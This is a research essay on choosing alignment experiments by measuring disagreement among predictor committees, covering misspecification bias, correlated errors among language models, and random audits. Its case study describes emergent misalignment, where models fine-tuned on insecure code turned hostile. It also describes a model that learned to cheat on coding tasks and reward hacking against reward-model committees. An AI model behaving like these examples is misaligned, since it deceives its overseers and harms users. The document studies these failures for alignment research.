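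The parties should also agree on how to tell whether a negative result is real or the test was too weak to detect the effect. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the Cogitate study showed the predicted bursts at both the start and the end. The same analysis did find that pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so it is less likely that the method simply missed it. An alignment team could run its test on a model it has deliberately trained to misbehave. If the test misses the problem there, a negative result on another model is only weak evidence that the other model doesn't have the problem.

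Some alignment disputes are about AI far more capable than today's, and a researcher may reasonably believe that no result on a current model bears on them. That researcher would give the same estimate after every possible result, so asking for those estimates before running the proposed experiment will show that it can't settle the dispute.

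## When disagreement picks the wrong experiment

Predictors can disagree sharply about an experiment that will teach the experimenter little. Sometimes this happens because the forecasts or the scoring are flawed, which a few checks will catch. The problem is harder when all of the committee's hypotheses are wrong, because the experiments it selects may be the ones that hide the mistake.

### Disputes that better predictors have settled

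In the earlier example, candidate F outscored candidate E because one predictor was guessing, even though the two competent predictors differed only on E. Weighting the predictors by their track record on finished experiments fixes this, but only once the guesser's weight is very small. At a weight of 5% instead of 33%, F still scores 0.115 bits and E only 0.028. E ranks first once the weight drops to about 1%.

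Reaching that point takes few past results. Suppose the competent predictors always forecast 0.9 for the outcome they expect and are right 90% of the time, while the guesser is just as confident but right only half the time. Each finished experiment then divides the guesser's odds by about 2.4 on average, so about five should be enough.

*ATLAS* uses track record to choose committee members. It checks how well networks trained on half of the experiments predict the other half, then draws the committee at random, giving higher odds to the kinds of network that predict better. The odds are fairly even in early rounds, when no network predicts well, and favour the best more strongly later. Drawing members with equal odds or taking only the top few also gave competitive results, perhaps because all the networks had learned from the same data. Language models asked about alignment experiments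 may differ more in competence than these networks did.

Weighting predictors by their track records favors those that do well on familiar experiments. A predictor that predicted broad misalignment from narrow training might have been wrong about many fine-tuning runs before 2025, so its weight might have been close to zero when the insecure-code experiment was proposed. Giving every predictor a small minimum weight preserves unusual views, but it also means using some runs to settle disputes that aren't real.

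### Noise and ambiguous wording

Suppose two predictors both expect a fine-tuned model to give misaligned answers 5% of the time, and the question is whether the model will "become misaligned". One predictor takes this to mean any misaligned answer in a thousand and forecasts 0.95. The other takes it to mean at least 20% of answers and forecasts 0.05. The expected gain is 0.71 bits, although the two agree about the model. Anyone who chooses a definition after the run also chooses which predictor gains weight.

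The question should therefore name the model, the training data, the test questions, the number of answers and the threshold. Asking each predictor for the rate it expects is also useful. Here both would have given 5%, which would have exposed the misunderstanding. Exact definitions take time to write, and they can miss results that nobody thought to measure. A researcher first noticed emergent misalignment by asking a question outside the planned test, so it helps to keep a model's full answers as well as the yes-or-no result.

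Random variation in the forecasts can also look like disagreement. Averaging repeated forecasts reduces this noise. To measure it, the experimenter can split one predictor's repeated forecasts into two halves and score them as if they came from different predictors. Any disagreement between the halves is noise, so if a candidate experiment scores no higher than this, the predictors probably don't disagree about it. Many repeats may be needed. When the ATLAS team tested its method of designing experiments on pairs of known agents, it averaged 10,240 simulated runs of each agent.

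### Questions that the predictors can't learn to answer

Some kinds of experiment keep a high disagreement score no matter how many of them the experimenter runs. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this in models that answer questions about pictures. They compared several rules for choosing training questions, including BALD, with random choice. Across five models and four datasets, no rule consistently beat random choice, and some did worse.

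To find out why, the team tracked a model's confidence in the correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, confidence stayed low throughout. The team sampled 100 of these questions from two of the datasets, and all of them fell into a few groups. Some required skills or knowledge the models lacked, such as reading a word on a car or knowing what a symbol stands for. Others had no single answer, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects. The selection rules picked such questions early and picked easier ones only as the hard ones ran out.

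Subtracting noise should in theory exclude these questions, but the formula subtracts only the noise that the predictors account for. If they give varying answers to a question that none of them can answer reliably, the formula counts the variation as disagreement, even though learning the correct answer doesn't reduce their disagreement.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the least learnable half of the questions, the selection rules at best needed only a third to a half as many questions as random choice. Removing a quarter helped less, and a tenth less still. This confirms the diagnosis, but an experimenter can't find such questions the same way, because the team identified them by training on all the answers. They suggest training a classifier to recognise such questions, or measuring learnability again after each round.

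An alignment lab could check whether each result improves the committee's forecasts for similar experiments. If several results from one group of experiments haven't improved those forecasts, the lab should give that group lower priority. But a group whose results nobody can predict may be where researchers most need a new hypothesis, so somebody should study those results before the lab gives up on the group.

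### The highest of many scores

The highest of many noisy scores is probably an overestimate, and it may not belong to the best candidate. Suppose 1,000 ordinary candidates each have a true gain of 0.1 bits, one has a gain of 0.2, and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score among the 1,000 will be about 0.26, so the best candidate ranks first only about 12% of the time. A longer list can make the choice worse, since with 10,000 ordinary candidates the chance falls to 4%.

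The remedy suggested earlier was to rescore a shortlist. If the experimenter takes the top 50 of the 1,001 and scores each with 25 times as many simulations, the best candidate wins about 64% of the time. The second round takes slightly more computation than the first, and it has to use fresh simulations because reusing the old ones would preserve the lucky errors. ATLAS does this kind of rescoring on the 128 schedules its searches produce in each round.

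Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, tested another remedy: choosing the experiment at random, with high-scoring ones much more likely to be picked. On a problem with ten adjustable settings, searching directly for the highest estimated score produced designs about 10% worse than the best possible, compared with about 2% for the random draw. Noise may not explain the whole difference, because the direct search improved only slightly when the team used 16 times as many simulated outcomes. With a random draw, the experimenter will sometimes run an experiment that really is worse than the top candidate.

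### A straight line through a curve

None of these remedies helps much with misspecification, where every hypothesis under consideration is false. Suppose an outcome y follows the curve y = x², where x is a setting the experimenter can vary from −1 to 1. Every predictor assumes a straight line, y = a + bx, and they disagree only about the intercept a and the slope b.

For predictors of this kind, the expected information gain from a test at x is

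½ × log₂(1 + V ÷ N),

where V is the variance of their forecasts at x and N is the variance of the noise. If a and b each start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, V is 1 + x². The forecasts therefore differ most at the two ends, where a difference in slope has the most effect. The table gives the gain in bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Setting of the next test | Before any test | After a test at 1 | After tests at 1 and −1 |
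|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.83 | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 3.33 | 2.84 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 3.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The experimenter tests one end and then the other, and both results are about 1. Only a nearly flat line fits them, so every predictor is now close to y = 1. At the centre, the predictors nearly agree on a value of 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.07, but the true value is 0. The centre also has the lowest score, so the next test and every test after it will be at an end.

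Surprising readings wouldn't change this. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the scores for a linear model with known noise don't depend on earlier readings, so an experimenter could choose all the tests in advance. Rainforth and colleagues add that the ends have the highest gain whatever the prior.

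Evenly spread tests would lead to the line y = 1/3, which is still wrong but has a sixth of the mean squared error of y = 1. The readings would also be low in the middle and high at the ends, so the experimenter would see that a straight line is the wrong shape.

In an alignment experiment, x could be the share of harmful examples in the training data. If every predictor expects misalignment to change steadily with that share, the rule will favour runs with no harmful examples and runs with only harmful examples. A failure that arises only in mixed data would go unnoticed.

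MacKay acknowledged the danger of misspecification in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). But according to *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021), he dismissed the related worry that chosen data are unrepresentative, arguing that Bayes' rule uses only the data, so it doesn't matter how the experimenter chose them. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this argument assumes a correct model.

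### How much harm the bias does

Sloman and colleagues simulated 1,000 programmes of 100 experiments each, in which the truth was a quadratic curve. When the learner assumed a straight line, choosing experiments by expected information gain led to worse predictions across the range than choosing them at random. The harm was greater the further the truth was from the best available line. When the learner assumed a quadratic or cubic formula, which could match the truth, choosing by expected information gain reduced the error faster than choosing at random, but both methods ended with the same error.

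They found the same pattern in simulated people choosing whether to accept gambles. The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice, but the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. Choosing the gambles by expected gain again did worse than choosing them at random. So the bias also occurs with models other than straight lines, and it is consistent with the earlier trials in which random choice did better.

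### Assuming more noise

Sloman and colleagues also found that the learner did better when it assumed noise ten times as large as it really was. Its chosen experiments then led to almost the same error as random ones. The extra noise helps mainly by making the forecasts less confident, which reduces the penalty for wrong ones. Little of the improvement came from better experiments, since the team got nearly the same improvement when they repeated the simulation with the original choices.

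In the straight-line example, the same change leaves the first two tests at the ends. The committee's forecast for the centre becomes about 0.67, give or take 1.15, a range that at least includes the true value of 0. But the gain from the first test falls from 3.83 bits to 0.79, so an experimenter who assumes this much noise needs many more runs to reach any conclusion, even a correct one.

### Counting some results more than others

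Farquhar and colleagues correct the bias after collecting the data. They give a result more weight the less likely the rule was to pick that experiment. On average, the weighted results represent the whole list of candidates. This works only if every candidate had some chance of selection, so the experimenter can't always run the one with the highest score. One option is to pick at random a tenth of the time.

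With 100 candidates and ten runs, their formula gives the first result a weight of 0.10 if it came from the top-ranked candidate and 9.2 if it came from any other. One random pick can therefore outweigh all the other results together. There is also a 35% chance that none of the ten runs will be a random pick, in which case the weights can't correct anything. These are serious drawbacks for a small programme of experiments.

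The correction improved predictions from linear regression but made neural networks slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a flexible network fits its training data too closely, which makes its error look too small. Unusually hard examples make the error look too large. The two biases partly cancel, so correcting only one can make the network worse. The method is safer for measuring how often a finished model fails, because this involves no further training.

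### Scoring information about predictions

Another repair, used in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, is to score an experiment by how much its result is expected to reduce our uncertainty about the outcome of another case, drawn at random from those that matter. MacKay had proposed a similar measure in 1992, as *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) points out.

In one simulation, BALD became less accurate as the list of candidates grew, because a longer list contains more extreme and irrelevant cases. With 100,000 candidates it did far worse than random choice, while the prediction-oriented score did well. The prediction-oriented score also matched or beat BALD on three standard datasets. Its advantage was clearest in a test with images of all ten digits where the user only needed to tell 1s from 7s.

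If every setting from −1 to 1 matters equally, this score changes the order of tests in the straight-line example. The centre scores 1.33 bits and each end 0.93, so the experimenter tests the centre first and measures 0. The second test is at one end and gives 1. The third is at the other end. The predictions there are now about −1, but the result is 1, so no straight line fits all three measurements.

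This success was partly luck, because the score still relies on the predictors' assumption of a straight line. If the truth were y = x − x³, all three tests would give 0 and suggest a flat line, even though the curve rises to 0.38 between them. The score also takes more computation. For yes-or-no outcomes, comparing each candidate with 100 sampled cases takes roughly 100 times as many calculations as BALD. Someone also has to decide which cases matter, although drawing them from the list of candidates worked well in the paper's image tests.

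### Designing for the worst case

Several recent methods are designed to make the score itself robust. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe two from 2025, one by Overstall's team and one by Barlas's team, that replace the probabilities in Bayes' rule with other measures of how well a hypothesis fits. A third, by Tang's team, subtracts a penalty when the chosen experiments differ too much from a reference set, which a laboratory may not have.

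Abdulsamad and colleagues' own method, maximin design, treats the choice as a game. The experimenter picks an experiment, then an imaginary opponent changes how the world works to make it as uninformative as possible. A limit on how far the opponent may depart from the committee's model stops it from making every experiment useless. In the solution, the experimenter raises the probability of the result under each hypothesis to a power α, between 0 and 1, before applying Bayes' rule. At α = 0.5, a result that would normally favour one hypothesis by nine to one favours it by only three to one. Experiments also score higher when their gain varies less from one possible result to another.

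The team tested the method on a linear regression and on a comparison of two success rates. In the comparison, the typical error of the estimates fell from 0.106 with the standard method to 0.071 at the best setting tested. In the regression, it fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. The standard method was badly overconfident in both problems, and lowering α reduced the overconfidence.

The predictors in these tests were wrong about the noise but right about the underlying relation, so the results provide little evidence about a committee that fits straight lines to a curved relation. In the straight-line example, maximin design would still start at the ends. At α = 0.5, the first test scores 3.33 bits at the ends and 2.84 at the centre. Lowering α in this example has the same effect on the scores as assuming more noise. It also has a similar drawback, since a very cautious setting leaves every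 experiment with almost no value. The experimenter has to choose α by judgement before seeing any data.

### Giving the predictors a better model

The most direct fix is to allow the predictors to be curves. Suppose each line can include a term cx², with the same prior for c as for a and b. The first two tests are still at the ends, but a flat line and a curve now both fit the readings. The predictors disagree about the centre, where a test has an expected gain of 2.84 bits, compared with 0.50 at either end. The third test is therefore run at the centre and reveals the curve.

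It is hard to know what to add to a flawed model. Yang, Dong and Wu (2026), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, consider physical models whose equations are partly wrong. They add a neural network to correct the equations and choose experiments that help train it. The network has so many parameters that calculating the expected gain can require an impractical amount of computation. Their method reduces the computation by grouping simulated results that lead to similar conclusions and sharing calculations within each group.

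Flexible statistical models such as Gaussian processes also don't assume that outcomes follow a line, but they have to estimate how quickly outcomes change with the setting. *Model-based Design for GPs* suggests starting with a few widely spaced tests, though it warns that wide spacing makes the outcomes look smoother than they are.

Although an experimenter can't add a quadratic term to a language model's beliefs, they can ask one copy to forecast as though the effect were strongest in the middle of the range, and another as though it appeared only in combination with something else. Each extra hypothesis takes prior probability away from the others, so a few broad alternatives are more practical than a long list. If the predictors then disagree about the middle of the range, the usual score will lead the experimenter to run an experiment there.

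## When every predictor makes the same mistake

A shared error is a mistake that all or most predictors make in the same direction. It causes little or no disagreement, so the experiment that would expose it gets a low score. The forecasts look the same as they would if the predictors were right. Considering a broader range of hypotheses helps only if someone thinks of the right one.

### Why the score can't detect a shared error

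Experiment C in the earlier example, with four forecasts of 0.02, had an expected information gain of zero. The result would be the same whether the true probability was 2% or 98%, because the formula doesn't include the true probability.

Small differences between the forecasts hardly change this. Forecasts of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 score 0.002 bits, compared with 0.104 for experiment D. If somebody runs the experiment anyway and the answer is yes, all four predictors gave that answer almost no chance, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other. It raises the weight of the predictor that forecast 0.03 from 25% to 37.5%, lowers the weight of the one that forecast 0.01 to 12.5%, and leaves the other two unchanged. The entropy of the weights falls by only 0.09 bits.

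Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995), derived an identity that shows what disagreement does reveal. It applies to predictors that forecast a number, such as a rate:

committee's squared error = members' average squared error − spread of their forecasts.

The committee's error is the error of its mean forecast, and the spread is the average squared distance of the members' forecasts from that mean. To see why the identity holds, write t for the true value, v for a member's forecast and m for the mean forecast. A member's error, v − t, is the sum of v − m and m − t, so its square is

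(v − m)² + (m − t)² + 2 × (v − m) × (m − t).

The last term disappears when we average over the members, because the differences v − m average to zero. This leaves the spread plus the committee's squared error.

In this invented example, two committees forecast the percentage of misaligned answers that a fine-tuned model will give, and the actual figure is 20%.

| Committee | Forecasts (%) | Members' average squared error | Spread | Committee's squared error |
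|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 361.5 | 0.5 | 361 |
| Divided | 0, 10, 30, 40 | 250 | 250 | 0 |

The experimenter can calculate the spread before the experiment but needs the result to calculate either error. Since a squared error can't be negative, the members' average error must be at least as large as the spread, so if the members disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The divided committee's spread means that its members' typical error must be at least about 16 percentage points. The united committee's spread sets a minimum of less than one point, although its members are off by about 19.

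As Krogh and Vedelsby point out, a small spread doesn't imply a small error. Networks trained on the same examples agree close to those examples because they have learned the answers there. But if they share a strong bias, they also agree far from the examples, where they may all be wrong.

### How similar language models' errors are

How much this matters depends on how often predictors share their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, called Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, from Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

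Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. The study estimates that, on Helm, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Competent predictors have less room to disagree, as we saw earlier, and these results suggest that their remaining mistakes are also more alike.

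The comparison with chance probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models that had nothing in common would often pick the same one. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions. Good models will then agree on the right answer, and the study will count it as a shared error.

Forecasting is closer to what a committee has to do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

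### The effective number of predictors

A simple formula translates such a correlation into a number of independent predictors. If n predictors have errors of equal variance and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n times the variance of one predictor's error. For k independent predictors it would be 1 ÷ k times that variance. Setting the two equal gives

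effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 therefore count as 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2 independent ones.

| Correlation | 3 predictors | 10 predictors | Unlimited predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.77, any number of additional models would be worth less than one independent predictor.

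Combining this formula with the identity shows how much of the predictors' squared error appears as disagreement. With three independent predictors, the share is 67% on average. With a correlation of 0.77, the share is only 15%, and the rest is error that the predictors have in common. Adding more predictors of the same kind can't raise the share above 23%.

The formula also leaves out any constant bias, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their average. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging forecasts leaves most of that bias in place, however many models are included.

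However, a correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the result, where the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If an event has a true chance of 50%, every forecaster who correctly says 50% is still off by 0.5, in the same direction. Two forecasters who each miss the true chance by about 0.1, independently, would have errors with a correlation of 0.96 on such questions.

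We can make a rough correction using the Metaculus community's forecasts, which had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If the community's whole error was unavoidable, removing that much shared variation from the models' errors leaves a correlation of about 0.5. The three models would then count as about 1.5 independent ones. The comparison is imperfect because people could follow the news while a question was open, and the models had only a description of the question. But even the corrected correlation is well above the range that Spiro cites for people.

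### Fifteen models and one vote

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. The majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%, which was worse than each of the four best models.

Part of the reason is that the vote counted weak and strong models equally. The average model was right on about 75% of the questions, so the vote improved on a typical member. But a majority vote of 15 models with that accuracy and independent errors would be right about 98% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

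Some of the questions that nearly every model missed depended on information none of them had. One concerned a court ruling from late 2024, after the models' training data ended, and two others referred to a government resolution whose text the models didn't receive. On others, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", but the models chose a specific option. Predictors of an alignment experiment can have both problems, because none has seen the result and all may favor a familiar outcome over an odd one.

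### Reward-model committees

Researchers encountered the same problem with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The language model can learn to give answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. One defence is to use several reward models and be wary of answers that they score differently.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that such committees reduced this exploitation. Committees whose members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training) did better than committees whose members differed only in their fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. Some forms of exploitation remained because all the members made similar errors. Gleave and Irving had suspected the same cause in their own trial a year earlier.

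More recent work has found a similar weakness in language models that grade other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the resulting scores tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. The grading model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Researchers are more likely to discover shared errors when training a language model than when choosing experiments. Training pushes the language model towards answers that every reward model overrates, so researchers may eventually notice strange answers with high scores. Predictors that share an error agree with each other, so choosing experiments by disagreement leads researchers away from the experiments that would reveal it.

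### Emergent misalignment as a shared error

Emergent misalignment is the clearest example in alignment research. Betley and colleagues found it by accident in a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model, when asked, rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100. It rated its own alignment at 40, which made the researchers wonder whether it really was misaligned. One of them suggested asking for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. It gave disturbing answers only when they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

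The model still refused to help make napalm, so the most obvious safety test would have confirmed what everyone expected. Everyone was wrong about how the model would answer questions that seemed to have nothing to do with safety.

The effect varies with the questions and the model. According to Quanta Magazine, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 5.9% of the time on a larger set of questions than the one used for the 20% figure. For GPT-4.1, a later model, Betley and colleagues report about 50%. They also produced the effect by training a model on number sequences that often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Other teams produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%.

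Emergent misalignment also appears in more realistic training. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who supervised the original study, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks, some of which the model could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding.

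In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models don't just learn the narrow task. They got a model to learn only the narrow task by adding a penalty during training, but without the penalty, models became generally misaligned. The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was less sensitive to small disturbances in the model.

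Evans's intuitive explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character of the assistant that the model plays. An assistant that secretly sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be strange, and there are few like it in the texts a model learns from, so fine-tuning more easily produces a generally malicious character. Evans offered this explanation after the result and says it isn't a full one. To predict the result, a committee in 2024 would have needed a member who already thought this way and was willing to apply the idea to insecure code.

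### The survey of researchers

Before publishing, the team surveyed other researchers to check whether they would have predicted the finding. It gave them a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. Evans says, in a post quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, that researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Soligo and colleagues describe the survey as pre-registered and say the experts failed to predict the result. Betley and colleagues know of nobody who had predicted this type of behaviour.

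Asking for predictions beforehand matters because the result seemed obvious to some people afterwards. In the journal's peer-review file, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one referee called the jump from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising". Another did not find it very surprising, because earlier research had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, so a small dataset could remove refusals in general.

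The team replied that losing the ability to refuse is a different phenomenon. It cited its comparison with models trained to stop refusing, and added that the insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests. The second referee's theory would have predicted a different result.

The survey is good evidence that the finding was unexpected, but it has two limits as evidence about committees. It was small (Evans calls it "a little survey" in the interview with 80,000 Hours), and it asked for ratings of surprise instead of probabilities. A researcher who gives a result a 10% chance and one who gives it 0.1% might both call it highly surprising. A committee of those two would score the experiment at 0.05 bits, which is low but not zero. Without the respondents' probabilities, we can't calculate the score that the insecure-code experiment would have received.

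We also can't tell from the survey how often researchers make the same mistake, because the team ran it in response to a strange result. Estimating the rate would require forecasts for many experiments, including those that turned out as everyone expected.

A few people did hold views that partly anticipated the result. One commentator quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment* had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably, but was still surprised. Suppose one of four predictors had forecast 30% based on such a view, while the other three forecast 2%. The experiment would have scored 0.11 bits, slightly more than D. One dissenter can be enough to make an experiment competitive, provided that they commit to a number and the committee hasn't already reduced their weight to almost nothing.

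Now that the finding is famous, predictors may make the opposite mistake. A committee of language models that have all read the original paper might confidently forecast broad misalignment where it won't appear. Evans notes that weaker models show much less misalignment after training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the responses differed in length. With the lengths equalised, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

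### When agreement is evidence

Agreement can still be strong evidence if the predictors are competent and their errors are reasonably independent. Suppose each predictor is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. With probability r, they all make the same forecast for a common reason, and otherwise they forecast independently. In this model, r is also the correlation between their errors. The table gives the odds that a unanimous answer is right.

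| Correlation | 1 predictor | 3 predictors | 10 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 729 to 1 | About 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 0.2 | 9 to 1 | 37 to 1 | 23 to 1 |
| 0.77 | 9 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Even a modest correlation among predictors removes most of the value of their agreement. With a correlation of 0.2, unanimity among ten predictors is weaker evidence than unanimity among three independent ones. Ten independent predictors that are each right 90% of the time would all be right on only 35% of questions, so agreement among all ten makes a common cause more likely.

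The Colombian law test shows that agreement can be evidence of a correct answer even among similar models. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so unanimous answers were right at least 95% of the time, while the average model was right 75% of the time. But most of the questions were about established law, which the models could have learned from existing texts. A similar record on finished alignment experiments would be better evidence that a committee's agreement can be trusted, though it might not extend to a new kind of experiment.

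Agreement between predictors should count for more when they work differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for signs of such differences in the outputs of 38 language models. They measured how much two models' responses had in common by how well a compression program shrank the responses together. They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests, after allowing for how tempting each wrong answer was.

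On this measure of shared failure, where zero means no more than chance, the pairs of models that worked most alike averaged 0.167 and the pairs that worked least alike averaged 0.086. Choosing models that work differently might therefore halve the excess of shared errors, but it wouldn't eliminate it. The relationship was also fairly weak, with a correlation of −0.22 after Tieman and Markou controlled for the models' ability and for how similar their responses were in meaning. Similarity of meaning didn't predict shared failure, which was about 0.14 for both the most and the least similar pairs.

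Human forecasters can serve as a different kind of predictor. On the Metaculus questions, their combined squared error was about half that of the best model. But language models learn from human writing and may pick up human mistakes. Before ChatGPT's release, the human forecasters' average errors across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the models'. Spiro suggests that the models inherited these biases, although five topics are too few to establish this.

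Accuracy on ordinary experiments can also be misleading when the outcome is rare. If only 2% of training runs produce a surprising failure, a predictor that always forecasts no failure is right 98% of the time. Its agreement with other predictors is no evidence that a run will avoid the failure, because it would make the same forecast for a run that was going to fail. The value of agreement depends on how likely the predictors are to forecast a failure when one is coming.

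Suppose an experimenter starts with a 5% probability that an experiment will reveal a failure, and three predictors that never raise false alarms all say it won't. If each had a 50% chance of foreseeing a real failure, independently of the others, the probability falls to 0.7%. If each had the same 50% chance but all three would have foreseen it or missed it together, the probability falls only to 2.6%. If none of them could have foreseen it, the probability stays at 5%.

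Before emergent misalignment was discovered, researchers were probably close to the last of these cases. Evans knows of no earlier theory or argument that predicted it, so hardly anyone had a reason to forecast it. The researchers' agreement would have been almost no reason for an experimenter to leave the insecure-code experiment in the backlog.

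## Testing what the predictors agree on

The disagreement score can't reveal a shared error, so an experimenter who wants to find one has to run some experiments that score low. The experimenter can pick these at random, add a hypothesis that all the predictors are wrong, or pay people to look for confident mistakes.

### Random audits

A random audit is an experiment chosen at random from those on which the predictors agree. For example, the experimenter could list every candidate experiment for which all the predictors assign at least a 95% chance to the same outcome, then pick some at random.

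If 5% of the agreed forecasts are wrong, the chance that n audits all miss the errors is 0.95ⁿ. Twenty audits therefore have a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and 59 audits have a 95% chance.

| Share of agreed forecasts that are wrong | 5 audits | 20 audits | 59 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Finding no errors gives only modest reassurance. After 20 audits without an error, the experimenter can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 audits without an error.

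A surprising result can occur even when the forecast was right. If every predictor gives a yes a 2% chance and they are all correct, 20 audits will produce at least one yes about a third of the time. The experimenter should repeat any surprising run with a new random seed. If the forecast was right, a second yes has only a 2% chance. This adds little to the cost because few runs will need repeating.

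Each audit costs as much as any other run, and most will confirm the shared prediction. A laboratory that can afford ten experiments might use two as audits. If the predictors are wrong in 5% of the cases where they agree, two audits have only about a 10% chance of finding an error. The laboratory could get more audits by having the predictors forecast finished experiments whose results they haven't seen, then checking the forecasts on which they agree. These checks cost almost nothing, but the experiments aren't a random sample, because researchers had reasons for running them.

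Audits are also bad at finding rare errors. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a program that looks for hate speech on web pages. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the program correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it had passed as harmless. Inspecting only the pages it had passed would reduce that number only to about 19,000.

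An audit also can't find a failure that nobody measures. The insecure-code model would have passed an audit whose only questions were about napalm. Nor can a random draw select an experiment that isn't on the list, and Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that scientists can fail to conceive of experiments, instruments and methods as well as theories.

### Auditing the forecasts that matter most

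Some agreed forecasts matter much more than others. A laboratory may release a model because every predictor expects that the last round of training did not make the model deceptive. An incorrect forecast about the model's style would not change what anyone does.

Suppose the predictors agree on 1,000 forecasts, safety decisions rest on 100 of them, and 5% are wrong both among those 100 and among the other 900. If the laboratory spreads 20 audits evenly, only about two will fall among the 100, and the chance of finding an error there is about 10%. If it reserves ten audits for the 100, the chance rises to about 40%, and it can still use the other ten to check the remaining 900.

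The experimenter then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall error rate. Each audit represents 10 forecasts in the small group and 90 in the large group. A single error therefore suggests an overall rate of 1% if it occurs in the small group and 9% if it occurs in the large group.

The experiments to audit should still be chosen at random within each group. Otherwise people may pick the ones they feel sure about, or avoid those whose failure would delay a release.

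### Adding a catch-all hypothesis

As mentioned earlier, experiment C can get a positive score if a catch-all hypothesis sets aside some probability for every predictor being wrong.

Suppose the experimenter gives the catch-all a weight of 0.1 and a forecast of 0.5 for every experiment. The four predictors in the earlier example share the other 0.9 equally. The table shows how this changes the expected information gain, in bits.

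| Experiment | Without the catch-all | With the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| A (all forecast 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| B (two forecast 0.9, two 0.1) | 0.531 | 0.478 |
| C (all forecast 0.02) | 0 | 0.131 |
| D (one forecasts 0.9, three 0.5) | 0.104 | 0.096 |

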